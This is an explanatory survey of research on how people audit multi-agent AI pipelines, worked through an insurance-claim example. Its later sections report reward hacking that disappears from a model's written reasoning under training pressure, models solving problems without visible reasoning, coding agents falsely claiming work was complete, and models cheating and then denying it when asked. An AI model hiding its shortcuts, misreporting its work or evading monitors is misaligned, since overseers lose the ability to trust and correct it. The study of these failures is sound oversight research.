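People often say a display helped them when their answers have hardly improved. In Hutter and Pradel's study, AgentStepper users rated their frustration at 2.4 out of 7 on average across the three tasks, compared with 5.4 for readers of raw logs, although the two groups understood the finance-program run about equally well. Some evaluations collect only opinions. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts gave an average rating of 4.43 to a diagram of a scientific agent's work and 2.51 to the raw dialogues, logs and code. These ratings are good evidence of how tiring logs are to read, but they don't show whether the experts understood the run correctly.

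*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured both confidence and accuracy in three studies with 12 people each. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and describes its plan, actions and progress in text. They could watch it, correct it and check its final answer. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, as did five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site. A much simpler task, putting a pizza in an online basket, failed only once in nine attempts. In that attempt, the log listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, but the browser showed two.

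The results of these attempts reflect the agent's mistakes as well as the reader's, so they don't measure how often people misread. But people often accepted a wrong result even though they had a full written account of the agent's actions and every opportunity to step in. All the participants worked for a large technology company and were familiar with agents.

In the second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of what the task required. The final study tested a new interface built around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were barely more accurate (0.18). Those who missed an error were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people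 who missed one with the old interface. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Free text makes this mistake particularly likely, because a language model can describe a sensible procedure whether or not each step went well. Suppose the insurer's assessor writes out how it got from 1,800 to a payment of 1,240. The steps are sensible and the arithmetic is right, but the 1,800 was a guess. A clerk who checks only the reasoning would approve the payment.

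### What developers trust

Before building VibeTrace, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents (eight software engineers, two product managers and two designers). Besides the final result, the users wanted to see how the agent had divided the task, which tools it had used and what state it had left things in. But they doubted the agent's own summaries. A trace often gives the agent's account of its actions without evidence that it took them, and the users preferred a record of actions they could observe.

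That preference is hard to keep up in practice. Yan and colleagues describe a user whose agent had compared two ways of designing a chat program but had failed to produce the web page he had asked for. He found three failed steps in the diagram and opened each one, but he read the agent's closing summary instead of tracing the remaining steps. He learned from the summary that the agent had lacked permission to write files, which had led to two of the failures.

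The insurer's clerk is in a similar position. The clerk can confirm from the scan that the invoice is missing a page, but the only evidence that the amount is a guess is the intake component's message.

Epperson and colleagues found that developers learned most by intervening in a run. They gave eight more people a list of the known faults and 30 minutes to edit the agents' messages and rerun the work from that point. Only two got the agents to produce the exact right answer, but participants said that seeing how a changed message altered the outcome helped them understand the system. They rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. An auditor who has only a stored trace can't edit messages or rerun the work.

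### No direct comparison

None of these experiments compared typed messages with free-text ones. The ordinary logs mixed the two, since a coding agent's log contains both tool calls with named arguments and the model's prose. The new displays changed the layout, added diagrams and colour, and grouped related steps. Some also added prose. AgentStepper, for example, uses a language model to summarise each event in one sentence, and Hutter and Pradel think these summaries are one reason its users did better. The improvements therefore don't show whether people understand a pipeline better from typed messages or free text.

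No published experiment appears to have tested how well people understand the same pipeline's messages in typed and free-text form. Bai and Shi have already produced materials for one by writing out one agent's finding in each of their three formats. The free-text finding is that a film director was born in Denver and another filmmaker in Poughkeepsie, so both were American and the answer is yes. The JSON version divides the same finding into fields for the evidence, the confidence, the next step and the proposed answer. A researcher could show people these messages, with errors planted in some, and count how many people notice.

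The nearest thing to such a test concerns a single model's reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 people looked for errors in a model's step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems:

| Form of the solution | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 73.5% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% |
| Interactive program | 82.5% |
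| Interactive graph | 85.6% |

The graph beat ordinary prose by 12.1 points. Text that people could step through accounts for 7.1 of those points, so more than half of the gain came without giving up prose. The remaining 5 points suggest that explicit structure helps people check reasoning. However, mathematical solutions suit this structure unusually well, because each step follows from earlier ones and the solutions are much shorter than an agent's run.

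A related study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), asked people to rate how interpretable several kinds of reasoning text were. They rated the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model lowest, summaries of it somewhat higher, and algorithm-generated reasoning known to be correct highest. The algorithm-generated reasoning differs from R1's in more than its form, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of structure.

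Medical research offers a more direct comparison, because hospitals use both free-text and structured radiology reports. *Multidisciplinary attitudes towards LLM-structured oncologic CT reports* asked radiologists, technologists, oncologists and students to rate cancer scan reports as free text and in a structured version produced with a language model. The average readability rating was 6.5 for free text and 6.8 for the structured version, a difference that could be chance. The clearest improvement was in how easily readers could find information, which rose from 6.0 to 7.1. If this carries over to pipelines, prose is about as easy to read as a structured report but harder to search. The study collected opinions rather than testing whether readers understood the reports correctly, and it presented the reports in a fixed order, which may have influenced the ratings. The results also may not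 apply to pipeline messages because radiology reports are written by one trained professional for another.

### The missing page

In *Implementation of structured reporting in clinical routine*, 51 physicians at one institution rated structured reports better for completeness, clarity and finding information quickly. But they also said that radiology reports will always need some unstructured content.

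The typed message has "documents_complete: no" and "amount: 1800", and nothing connects the two. A clerk could reasonably assume that the customer left out a photograph and that the amount came from the invoice. A clerk who reads the free-text message can infer that the total was on the missing page and ask the customer for that page instead of all the papers again.

Prose can also express doubt about one particular fact. "The amount, 1,800, is a guess" casts no doubt on the burst pipe or the kitchen floor. If the insurer used a single confidence field for the whole message, a value of "low" would leave the clerk to work out which part was uncertain.

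Free text can also include information that nobody planned for, such as a remark in the customer's letter that the pipe belongs to the flat upstairs, in which case the neighbour's insurer may owe some of the money. Forms may even affect what people look for. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Structured Reporting Web Tool*, on reports of enlarged aortas, cites a concern that structured reporting makes doctors less curious about unexpected findings.

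Readers have more trouble finding an agent's reasons, even in prose. One researcher told Suh and colleagues that an agent had discarded promising hypotheses without giving a reason. In another case, the researcher discovered by accident that the agent's experiment had a sampling limit of 20 instead of 2,000. A required field for the sample size would probably have exposed that error, because 20 is obviously too low, but the discarded hypotheses needed an explanation that the agent hadn't written. Suh and colleagues' system, Atlas, therefore records a reason whenever the agent rules out a line of research and shows it beside the lines the agent pursued. Fourteen researchers said they understood the agent's decisions better with Atlas than with an ordinary chat window, though the study relied on self-ratings.

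A reason may also make a decision easier to accept. When one agent offered a researcher several options and explained each, he took its top recommendation about 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or a well-explained option may be hard to turn down, and the interviews don't show which.

A free-text message can also mislead by leaving things out. According to the report on aortas, when a free-text report omits a measurement, the reader can't tell whether anyone took it. The insurer's free-text message has the same problem because it doesn't have to mention the customer's papers.

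## Are typed messages and formal rules easy for people to read?

The insurer's typed message must include a yes or no value for whether the papers are complete. This precision does not necessarily make the message's structure clear to people.

An auditor might have to read a single record, such as the three lines about the kitchen floor. The auditor would need the schema to find out what else the intake component could have written. They would need the rules that govern records, such as "an amount above 2,000 needs an approval code" or "no payment before a clerk's approval", to find out what the pipeline would have stopped. Researchers have mostly tested people on rules, which are probably the hardest of the three to read.

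### A game of capture the flag

Engineers often write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, a notation with symbols for ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One such rule, which Nikolaou and colleagues' model checker could enforce, is that every incident ticket must eventually close. Researchers often call these rules interpretable because each has one exact meaning.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed people could understand rules in temporal logic. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

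Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 positions in a simple game of capture the flag. The blue side wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding red pieces, which never move. Each position came with a rule limiting blue's moves, written in signal temporal logic (STL), which can refer to times and measurements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that follows the rule wins, some of those plans lose, or no plan can follow the rule.

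As a simplified example, a rule might require blue to stay away from red for the first 20 steps and to stand on the flag at some point during them. Blue could follow this rule without winning, by reaching the flag and staying there. A reader could miss this because it's easy to picture blue dodging red, taking the flag and running home.

Participants received instructions, practice questions with feedback, and a small payment for each right answer. They averaged 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but accepting every rule without reading it would score about 50%, because half of the rules did guarantee a win.

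Siu and colleagues presented the rules as formulas, as English text with one condition per line, or as decision trees. People preferred the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. With 1,860 judgements, the study would probably have detected a large effect, so unfamiliar symbols are probably not the main difficulty.

People tended to accept rules, so they were usually right when a rule guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped as soon as they had thought of one winning plan. That habit is a problem for an auditor, who reads rules largely to find out what they fail to prevent. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but their confidence was very high and did not differ significantly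 between right and wrong answers.

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people look beyond the first plan. They asked 55 people to judge ten rules each as valid or invalid in a similar game. Two groups had to draw example runs before answering. To call a rule valid, they needed three runs that followed it and won, and to call it invalid, they needed one that followed it and lost. For one of these groups, software also checked whether each run followed the rule.

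| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew example runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew example runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be chance. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that people drew broke the rule they were supposed to follow. The overall average of 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%, because guessing between two answers gives 50%. The tendency to accept bad rules was not statistically significant this time, so it is less certain than the low accuracy. One participant found a promising method of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, then asking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers and compliance officers, who may be better at this because they look for loopholes professionally.

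Recent papers still make untested claims about readability. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes software that learns STL rules from wireless network data, and says operators can "validate, understand, and act upon" them. Its experiments used a simulated mobile game and measurements from a test network, so they didn't test whether operators understand the rules. *SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students to rate how much generated specifications helped them understand a program, but didn't test their understanding.

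### "Until" and "always"

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) identified specific misreadings of linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler notation without measurements. The project began after two of them attended a research talk that opened with a short introduction to LTL. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

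Suppose the insurer adopts the rule "the claim is on hold until a clerk approves it". In LTL, this rule also requires a clerk to approve the claim eventually. About half of a class of 57 logic students missed that requirement, as did 9 of 11 students in a later group. Other people assumed that the hold must end when the clerk approves the claim, which the rule doesn't require.

When people wrote rules, their most common mistake was to leave out "always". In LTL, "the amount is at most 5,000" applies only to the first moment of a run unless "always" comes before it. A program that enforced the rule as written would let a payment of 50,000 through at the next step.

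Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later surveyed more groups, including people at a specialist symposium on a version of LTL for runs that end:

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had met LTL before | 15% | 28% |
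| 24 people from the specialist symposium and their colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 31 novices who had only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The percentages are shares of answers rather than of people, and different groups got different questions, so small gaps between rows mean little. Every group found reading easier than writing. Teaching can help a good deal, since one university class in the later surveys got 92% of its ordinary LTL questions right after a lecture. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) turns the misreadings into material for a tutoring program.

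In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) say they think the core ideas of temporal logic are easy but the notation puts people off. In their browser game, a young wizard can cast a spell only when the formula on a card is true, so players have to learn to read formulas to win. They describe the game's design but don't measure how well players understand the formulas. They intend the game as a first introduction to logic, not as full training.

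### Rules closer to a validator's

Temporal logic may be an unfairly hard test, because most of the insurer's validation rules concern one message at one moment. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested people on assertions, which are closer to those rules. An assertion is a line of code that checks a result, much as a validator checks a message. In the study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, read short functions with assertions written by a language model and judged whether each assertion was correct.

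The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 either way. One function returned the items that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion about it looked plausible but kept duplicates, so it rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised the error.

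Explanations in English didn't improve accuracy overall, even when they matched the assertion exactly. Explanations that omitted one of the assertion's conditions made people more confident than no explanation (4.25 against 3.99), and accuracy was, if anything, lower. An incomplete comment beside a rule may therefore be worse than no comment.

People were better at judging assertions that checked a value's type, and worse at judging those of the form "if this, then that". Programmers in a follow-up study often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, which works well for a list of simple requirements. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, but they are consistent with a plain schema being easier to judge than the insurer's conditional rule about approval codes.

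Rules in a familiar notation can also be hard to read. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested rules in JSON that control who can open files stored in Amazon's cloud. In one example, a musician wants to publish songs from one folder and lyrics from another. One statement allows everybody to open every file, and another denies access to every file that is *not* in those folders. To see what is public, a reader has to combine the two short statements and undo a double negative.

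The 41 participants were graduate students and current or former software engineers. They first answered questions from the raw JSON and then answered the same questions with a summary from a tool called PolicySummarizer:

| Question | Correct, raw JSON | Correct, summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which files do these rules open? | 61% | 100% |
| Name an open location outside the reports folder | 71% | 85% |
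| What became accessible after a rewrite? (Nothing) | 44% | 95% |
| What stopped being accessible? (Nothing) | 39% | 93% |

The rewritten rules had the same effect as the old ones, but most people thought the effect had changed. On this rewriting task, at least, they seemed to know they were struggling, since their average confidence with the raw JSON was 2.8 out of 5.

Participants saw every question twice, and the practice may have helped them considerably. Vatsa and colleagues cautiously estimate that it could explain all of the gain on the question about an outside location and half or slightly more of the gain on the other three, but not the rest. As in Joshi's study of failure reports, participants could largely repeat what they had been given. But PolicySummarizer's answer is much safer to repeat, because ordinary software first works out exactly which files the rules make accessible,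 and a language model then shortens the result. The software compares the two versions and discards the short one if they differ by more than the user allows.

### What carries over to a single record

None of these experiments tested people on a filled-in record or a simple schema. A reader of "amount: 1800" has to understand one number, whereas Siu and colleagues' participants had to consider every plan that a rule permits. The 45% is therefore almost no evidence of how well a clerk would read the intake message.

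A schema falls somewhere between a record and a rule in how easy it is to read. The insurer's schema permits 30,006 messages, but a reader can consider its three fields one at a time because the value of one doesn't restrict the others. Once amounts above 2,000 need an approval code, the reader has to consider two fields together, and exceptions to that rule would add more combinations. Reading probably gets harder as the combinations multiply, although Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity among their own rules.

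Auditors need the records to find out why a customer received 1,240. If they also want to know whether the pipeline could ever pay without approval, they need to understand the rule that forbids it. A model checker can prove that every payment follows a clerk's approval, but a run in which the clerk approved a different claim would also satisfy that rule. Somebody has to notice that the rule should require the approval and the payment to have the same claim number.

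### Records of human actions

Typing a message doesn't determine how readable it is. The insurer's payments component could record the same payment in either of these ways:

```
action: pay_customer
amount: 1240
reason: water_damage
```

```
op: 17
dst: 88213
amt: 124000
```

A validator can check both records equally well. A clerk can understand the upper one immediately, but to read the lower one they would need to know that 17 means a payment, 88213 is the customer's account, and the system counts in hundredths. The upper record is also quicker to read than a paragraph about the same payment.

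*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds a programming language on records of this kind. A program in this language can only propose actions, such as sending an email or moving money, by producing an "intent" that records the action, its target and its details. Other software compares the intent with a set of rules, logs the decision, and then carries out the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. McCann argues that a compliance officer can understand a proposal to email a client with the subject "Invoice #4821", but not the line of code that would send the email.

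That's plausible, but McCann didn't test it by having compliance officers read the records. The evaluation measured the delay that the checks add (about half a millisecond each) and compared the implementation with its specification on more than 70,000 random inputs. McCann also proved 454 theorems by machine and simulated an agent that handles refunds. Comparing a record with a plain sentence about the email would also be a harder test than comparing it with code.

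Some indirect evidence supports wording records in terms that people already use. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), people rated short, plain-language labels for the terms of privacy policies 7.4 out of 10 for understandability, on average. But they were rating their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they had understood the terms correctly.

Designers have applied the same idea to rules. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a language for access rules whose wording resembles English. Its rules specify who can do what, to which target and under what conditions. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses another such language, Rego, partly on the grounds that its readable syntax lets non-technical users check a model's output. That claim needs testing before anybody relies on it, because English helped so little in the capture-the-flag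 game.

In McCann's simulation, 200 refund requests produced 847 intents. The rules allowed 423, refused 312 and referred 112 to a person. At ten seconds each, an officer could read the 112 in under 20 minutes. The insurer relies on the rules alone for the other 735, and people find rules much harder to judge than records.

People who find a formal rule hard to read can instead look at what it does to familiar cases. McCann replayed the simulated intents with the refund limit raised from 500 to 1,000 dollars, and 89 of the 312 refusals became approvals. A manager could look through those 89 refunds and decide whether the new limit is sensible without reading the rule. But the replay covers only cases that have already come up, so it could miss a loophole that no customer has used yet.

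## Does a readable message show what the component did?

A clerk can understand every word of the insurer's intake message and still be wrong about how the intake component arrived at it. A language model may write out its working, then write the message, and later answer questions about both. For the kitchen-floor claim, the three texts might be:

| Text | When the model writes it | Example | Who reads it |
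|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Before the message | "The total is on the missing page. A floor like this costs about 1,800, and the field needs a number." | Often nobody |
| Message | When it hands over the work | "The claim is for water damage. The amount is 1,800." | The assessor |
| Later account | When a clerk asks about the amount | "I took the amount from the invoice." | The clerk |

Here the reasoning, the message and the later account are all in clear English. The reasoning is right about the amount, the message leaves out where the amount came from, and the later account is false.

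### What the assessor received

The message is the strongest evidence of how the pipeline came to pay, because the assessor acted on it. If the message lists 1,800 without a warning, the intake component did not warn the assessor, whatever it had worked out beforehand. This holds even if the component is unreliable, as long as the trace stores exactly what the assessor received. An auditor should also look at the assessor's standing instructions and tool results, which may explain more of the decision than the message does.

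The message doesn't show why the sender wrote it. The 1,800 could come from an invoice, a typical price, or another claim the model had in view, and the text would be the same. Zhou and colleagues object that a receiving agent can't recover the sender's internal state from its words, and neither can an auditor.

A reader also can't tell from the message how the receiver used it. Suppose the intake component does write "the amount is a guess". A clerk who reads this in the trace will probably assume that the assessor took it into account, but it may have had no effect on the assessor's output. The insurer can test this by running the assessor 20 times with the sentence and 20 times without it. If the assessor pays 1,240 equally often either way, the warning probably made little difference.

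### Shortcuts that the reasoning left out

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, could supply what the message lacks, such as where the 1,800 came from. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a new opportunity for safety, because people can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile.

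Training can make a model's readable reasoning a less reliable record of what the model did. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

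If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, these percentages translate into the following counts:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Somebody who searched the reasoning for hacking words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half. By this estimate, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Even at the end, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts in its reasoning. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, so the penalty very likely caused the drop in mentions. Google uses the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write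 in their reasoning.

Models also differ in how well they can control this text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Google's results and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled its reasoning better than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet.

### Forty minutes without notes

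The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

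One of these properties is a model's need to write its working down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems of up to about six minutes. AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

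OpenAI's view changed during 2026. In March it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-generated text can both make models better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

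This evidence is about what models can do, since AISI tested omission only on instruction and gave no figures for ordinary use. But it weakens the inference that a model that wrote little did little. A clerk would need a few minutes to assess a claim for a kitchen floor. If the mathematics results are any guide, a strong model could decide the claim without writing any reasoning, and any reasoning it did write would be optional.

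The trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The method uses no monitor, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. It helped in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative after compression, after training against a monitor, or after training on synthetic documents. However, reasoning can predict an answer without being true. If a model guesses an amount of 1800, "The invoice total is 1,800" predicts that answer at least as well as the honest "1,800 is a typical price", so the reward might not favour the honest version.

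### From reasoning to messages

These findings apply only partly to messages, because the next component depends on the message. If the assessor can get the policy number only from the intake component, the intake component has to include it in its message or the claim fails. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning must still send the facts the receiver needs.

Nothing forces a component to report everything it did. The pipeline runs just as smoothly if the assessor never learns that the amount is a guess, but auditors often want facts like this.

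Google's result may be a worse sign for messages than for reasoning. The penalty reached the reasoning by accident, whereas developers routinely reward and penalise models for their outputs, which include messages to other components. A builder can create the same pressure without any training. Suppose the assessor sends every claim that contains the word "guess" to a clerk, and the insurer then tunes the intake prompt to reduce the number of claims that clerks see. The prompt that scores best could well be one that stops the model from writing "guess" even though it is still guessing the amounts. This is an inference from how the penalty worked, since none of these studies tested messages between components.

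The findings apply more directly when a pipeline passes along the reasoning itself. Some researchers build teams of agents in which each agent's full chain of thought becomes the next agent's input. An auditor then at least knows that the next agent received that reasoning.

### The component's later account

When a clerk asks the intake component where the 1,800 came from, the model writes a new answer. Like the clerk, it usually has only the stored record to go on, and it can produce a plausible answer whether or not the record contains the reason.

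Coding agents offer the best evidence, because they usually finish with a report that researchers can compare with a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examined 5,115 sessions and found that reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of a session's actions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so most of that omission is unavoidable. Omission is also a poor warning sign, since reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

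False claims are a more serious problem than short reports. *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build and improve other agents, checked the agents' final reports against their recorded actions and delivered files. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks that had got worse. In this small sample, admissions of failure were more reliable than claims of success.

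Asking a component directly what it did may not help either. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Components in a pipeline often report their work in messages to other components. When an agent tells the orchestrator "all tests pass", the message shows what the orchestrator was told, but it is only weak evidence that the tests passed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The user may then read a claim that nobody has checked. The paper also cites a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes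 found. That is a share of detected episodes, so it doesn't show how common false reports are in ordinary sessions.

### Shorthand

Builders pay for prose by the token and wait for it to be generated, so they have reasons to shorten it. The intake message could shrink to "wtr, kitchen flr, inv p2 missing, 1800 est". A clerk can still read that, and "est" still marks the amount as an estimate. Another round of cuts would probably remove "est", because the assessor can calculate a payment without it.

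*Beyond tokens* lists hedging, politeness and vague references among the overheads that make prose inefficient. It also criticizes short text messages for leaving out a model's uncertainty. Both criticisms are reasonable, but prose expresses uncertainty through hedging, so a builder who cuts hedges may also remove information about how uncertain the model is. Similarly, in Bakker and Anwar's experiments, compression was one of the three treatments that made reasoning less informative.

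### Messages without words

Some researchers want components to communicate without words. As a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers for each token and stores some of them in a key-value cache, a working memory that it consults at each step. Ordinarily, the sender turns its internal state into text one token at a time, and the receiver computes a new state from that text. In latent communication, the sender sends the numbers instead, often the whole cache, and the receiver continues as if it had read and computed everything itself.

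The efficiency argument is partly about time, because the sender skips the slow work of writing and the receiver skips the reading. It is also about how much information a message can carry. A token chosen from a typical vocabulary can carry at most 15 to 17 bits, slightly more than the 14.9 bits in the insurer's whole typed message. *Beyond tokens* puts the raw capacity of a single hidden state, the list of numbers a model holds for one token at one layer, at more than 40,000 bits. But raw capacity is a poor guide to how much useful information a state contains or how much of it the receiver can use.

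*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known version, LatentMAS. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others takes up to 80 reasoning steps, feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input, and then passes its cache to the next component. Zou and colleagues report that, compared with single models and with teams that exchange text, LatentMAS had accuracy up to 14.6% higher, produced 70.8 to 83.7% fewer output tokens, and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster.

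LatentMAS reduces output tokens more dependably than it improves accuracy. On one set of easy science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 99.1% with text and 98.8% with LatentMAS, but it used 2,085 output tokens with text and 490 with LatentMAS. Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS improved accuracy by an average of 2.8% over the same sequence of agents using text.

*Beyond tokens* lists larger gains for other systems, including accuracy up to 27% higher for one that passes a single hidden state and speeds up to 24 times higher for another on long inputs. It warns against comparing these figures, because the studies used different models, hardware and definitions of speed. Latent messages also save time only if:

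time saved > setup + size of message ÷ network speed + time to align the numbers + time to insert them

Whether sending a model's cache is faster than writing a text message depends on the connection. A model that stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of 36 layers, at two bytes a number, has a cache of about 295 megabytes after 2,000 tokens. Sending that cache takes about a quarter of a second over a 10-gigabit link and 24 seconds over a 100-megabit one. If the text message would have taken four seconds to write, sending the cache saves time only on the faster link. Researchers are working on smaller messages. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), for example, sends the cache of just one layer.

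### Does the cache carry the thought?

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested what a latent message contributes. They ran LatentMAS normally, then replaced each cache sent to the receiver with one from a different question, with zeros, or with random numbers.

On standard benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with a cache from the wrong question as with the right one. For the main models, the difference in accuracy was within 2.8 points, the average gain that Zou and colleagues had claimed. On one set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using a cache from another question lowered it by 0.4. The receiver apparently benefited from having some well-formed cache but hardly used what it contained about the question, presumably because it could already answer on its own.

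The result was very different when the receiver needed the information. The sender saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, an 8-billion-parameter model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that lacked the answer, it got 23 to 25%, about the rate of guessing among four options. With a cache from another question, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time. So the channel carries content, and the receiver often acts on it even when it is wrong. Of two other latent systems given the same test, one passed on part of the information and the other passed on none that Cheng and colleagues could detect.

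Learning this much required hundreds of questions per condition and the ability to swap caches inside the system. With text messages, a person could have seen at once that a message was about the wrong question. An auditor of a latent pipeline cannot check this by reading. If the insurer adopted LatentMAS, the trace of the kitchen-floor claim would contain several hundred megabytes of numbers and a decision to pay 1,240, but no sentence about a missing page.

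People also can't detect tampering in a cache by looking at it, so *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that breaks if anyone alters the cache in transit. An intact watermark shows only that the cache arrived unchanged, not what information it gave the receiver.

*Beyond tokens* suggests sending a short readable statement with the numbers in pipelines that need an audit. The survey says that the two must match in meaning, which is hard to ensure. If the receiver acts on the numbers, the statement is only the sender's account of the message, with the same weaknesses as a coding agent's final report.

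For now, technical limits keep many pipelines from having this problem. LatentMAS needs access to the models' internal numbers, and its agents must all run the same model, so an insurer that buys its intake model from one company and its assessor from another will keep sending text between them.

### Fields that a log can contradict

Typed fields can be false too, and researchers have found false claims of success in both typed fields and prose. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion, some in closing sentences and some in status fields, with what the agents achieved on two benchmarks.

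A program can compare a field with a record that the model didn't write. Suppose the intake message has a field called pages_opened, and the insurer's document software logs every page that a component opens. If the field contains 2 and the log shows 1, a line of code can find the contradiction. The sentence "I reviewed the full invoice" makes much the same claim, but a program would first have to work out which pages it covers. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes that prose is also difficult to check because one report can combine several steps and refer to different versions of the same file.

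How much the log can settle depends on what the field describes:

| Field | What the insurer can compare it with |
|---|---|
| pages_opened: 2 | The log of opened pages |
| price_tool_used: yes | The log of tool calls |
| customer_notified: yes | The mail server's record of sent messages |
| amount_is_fair: yes | Nothing in the log |
| reason: typical price | Nothing in the log |

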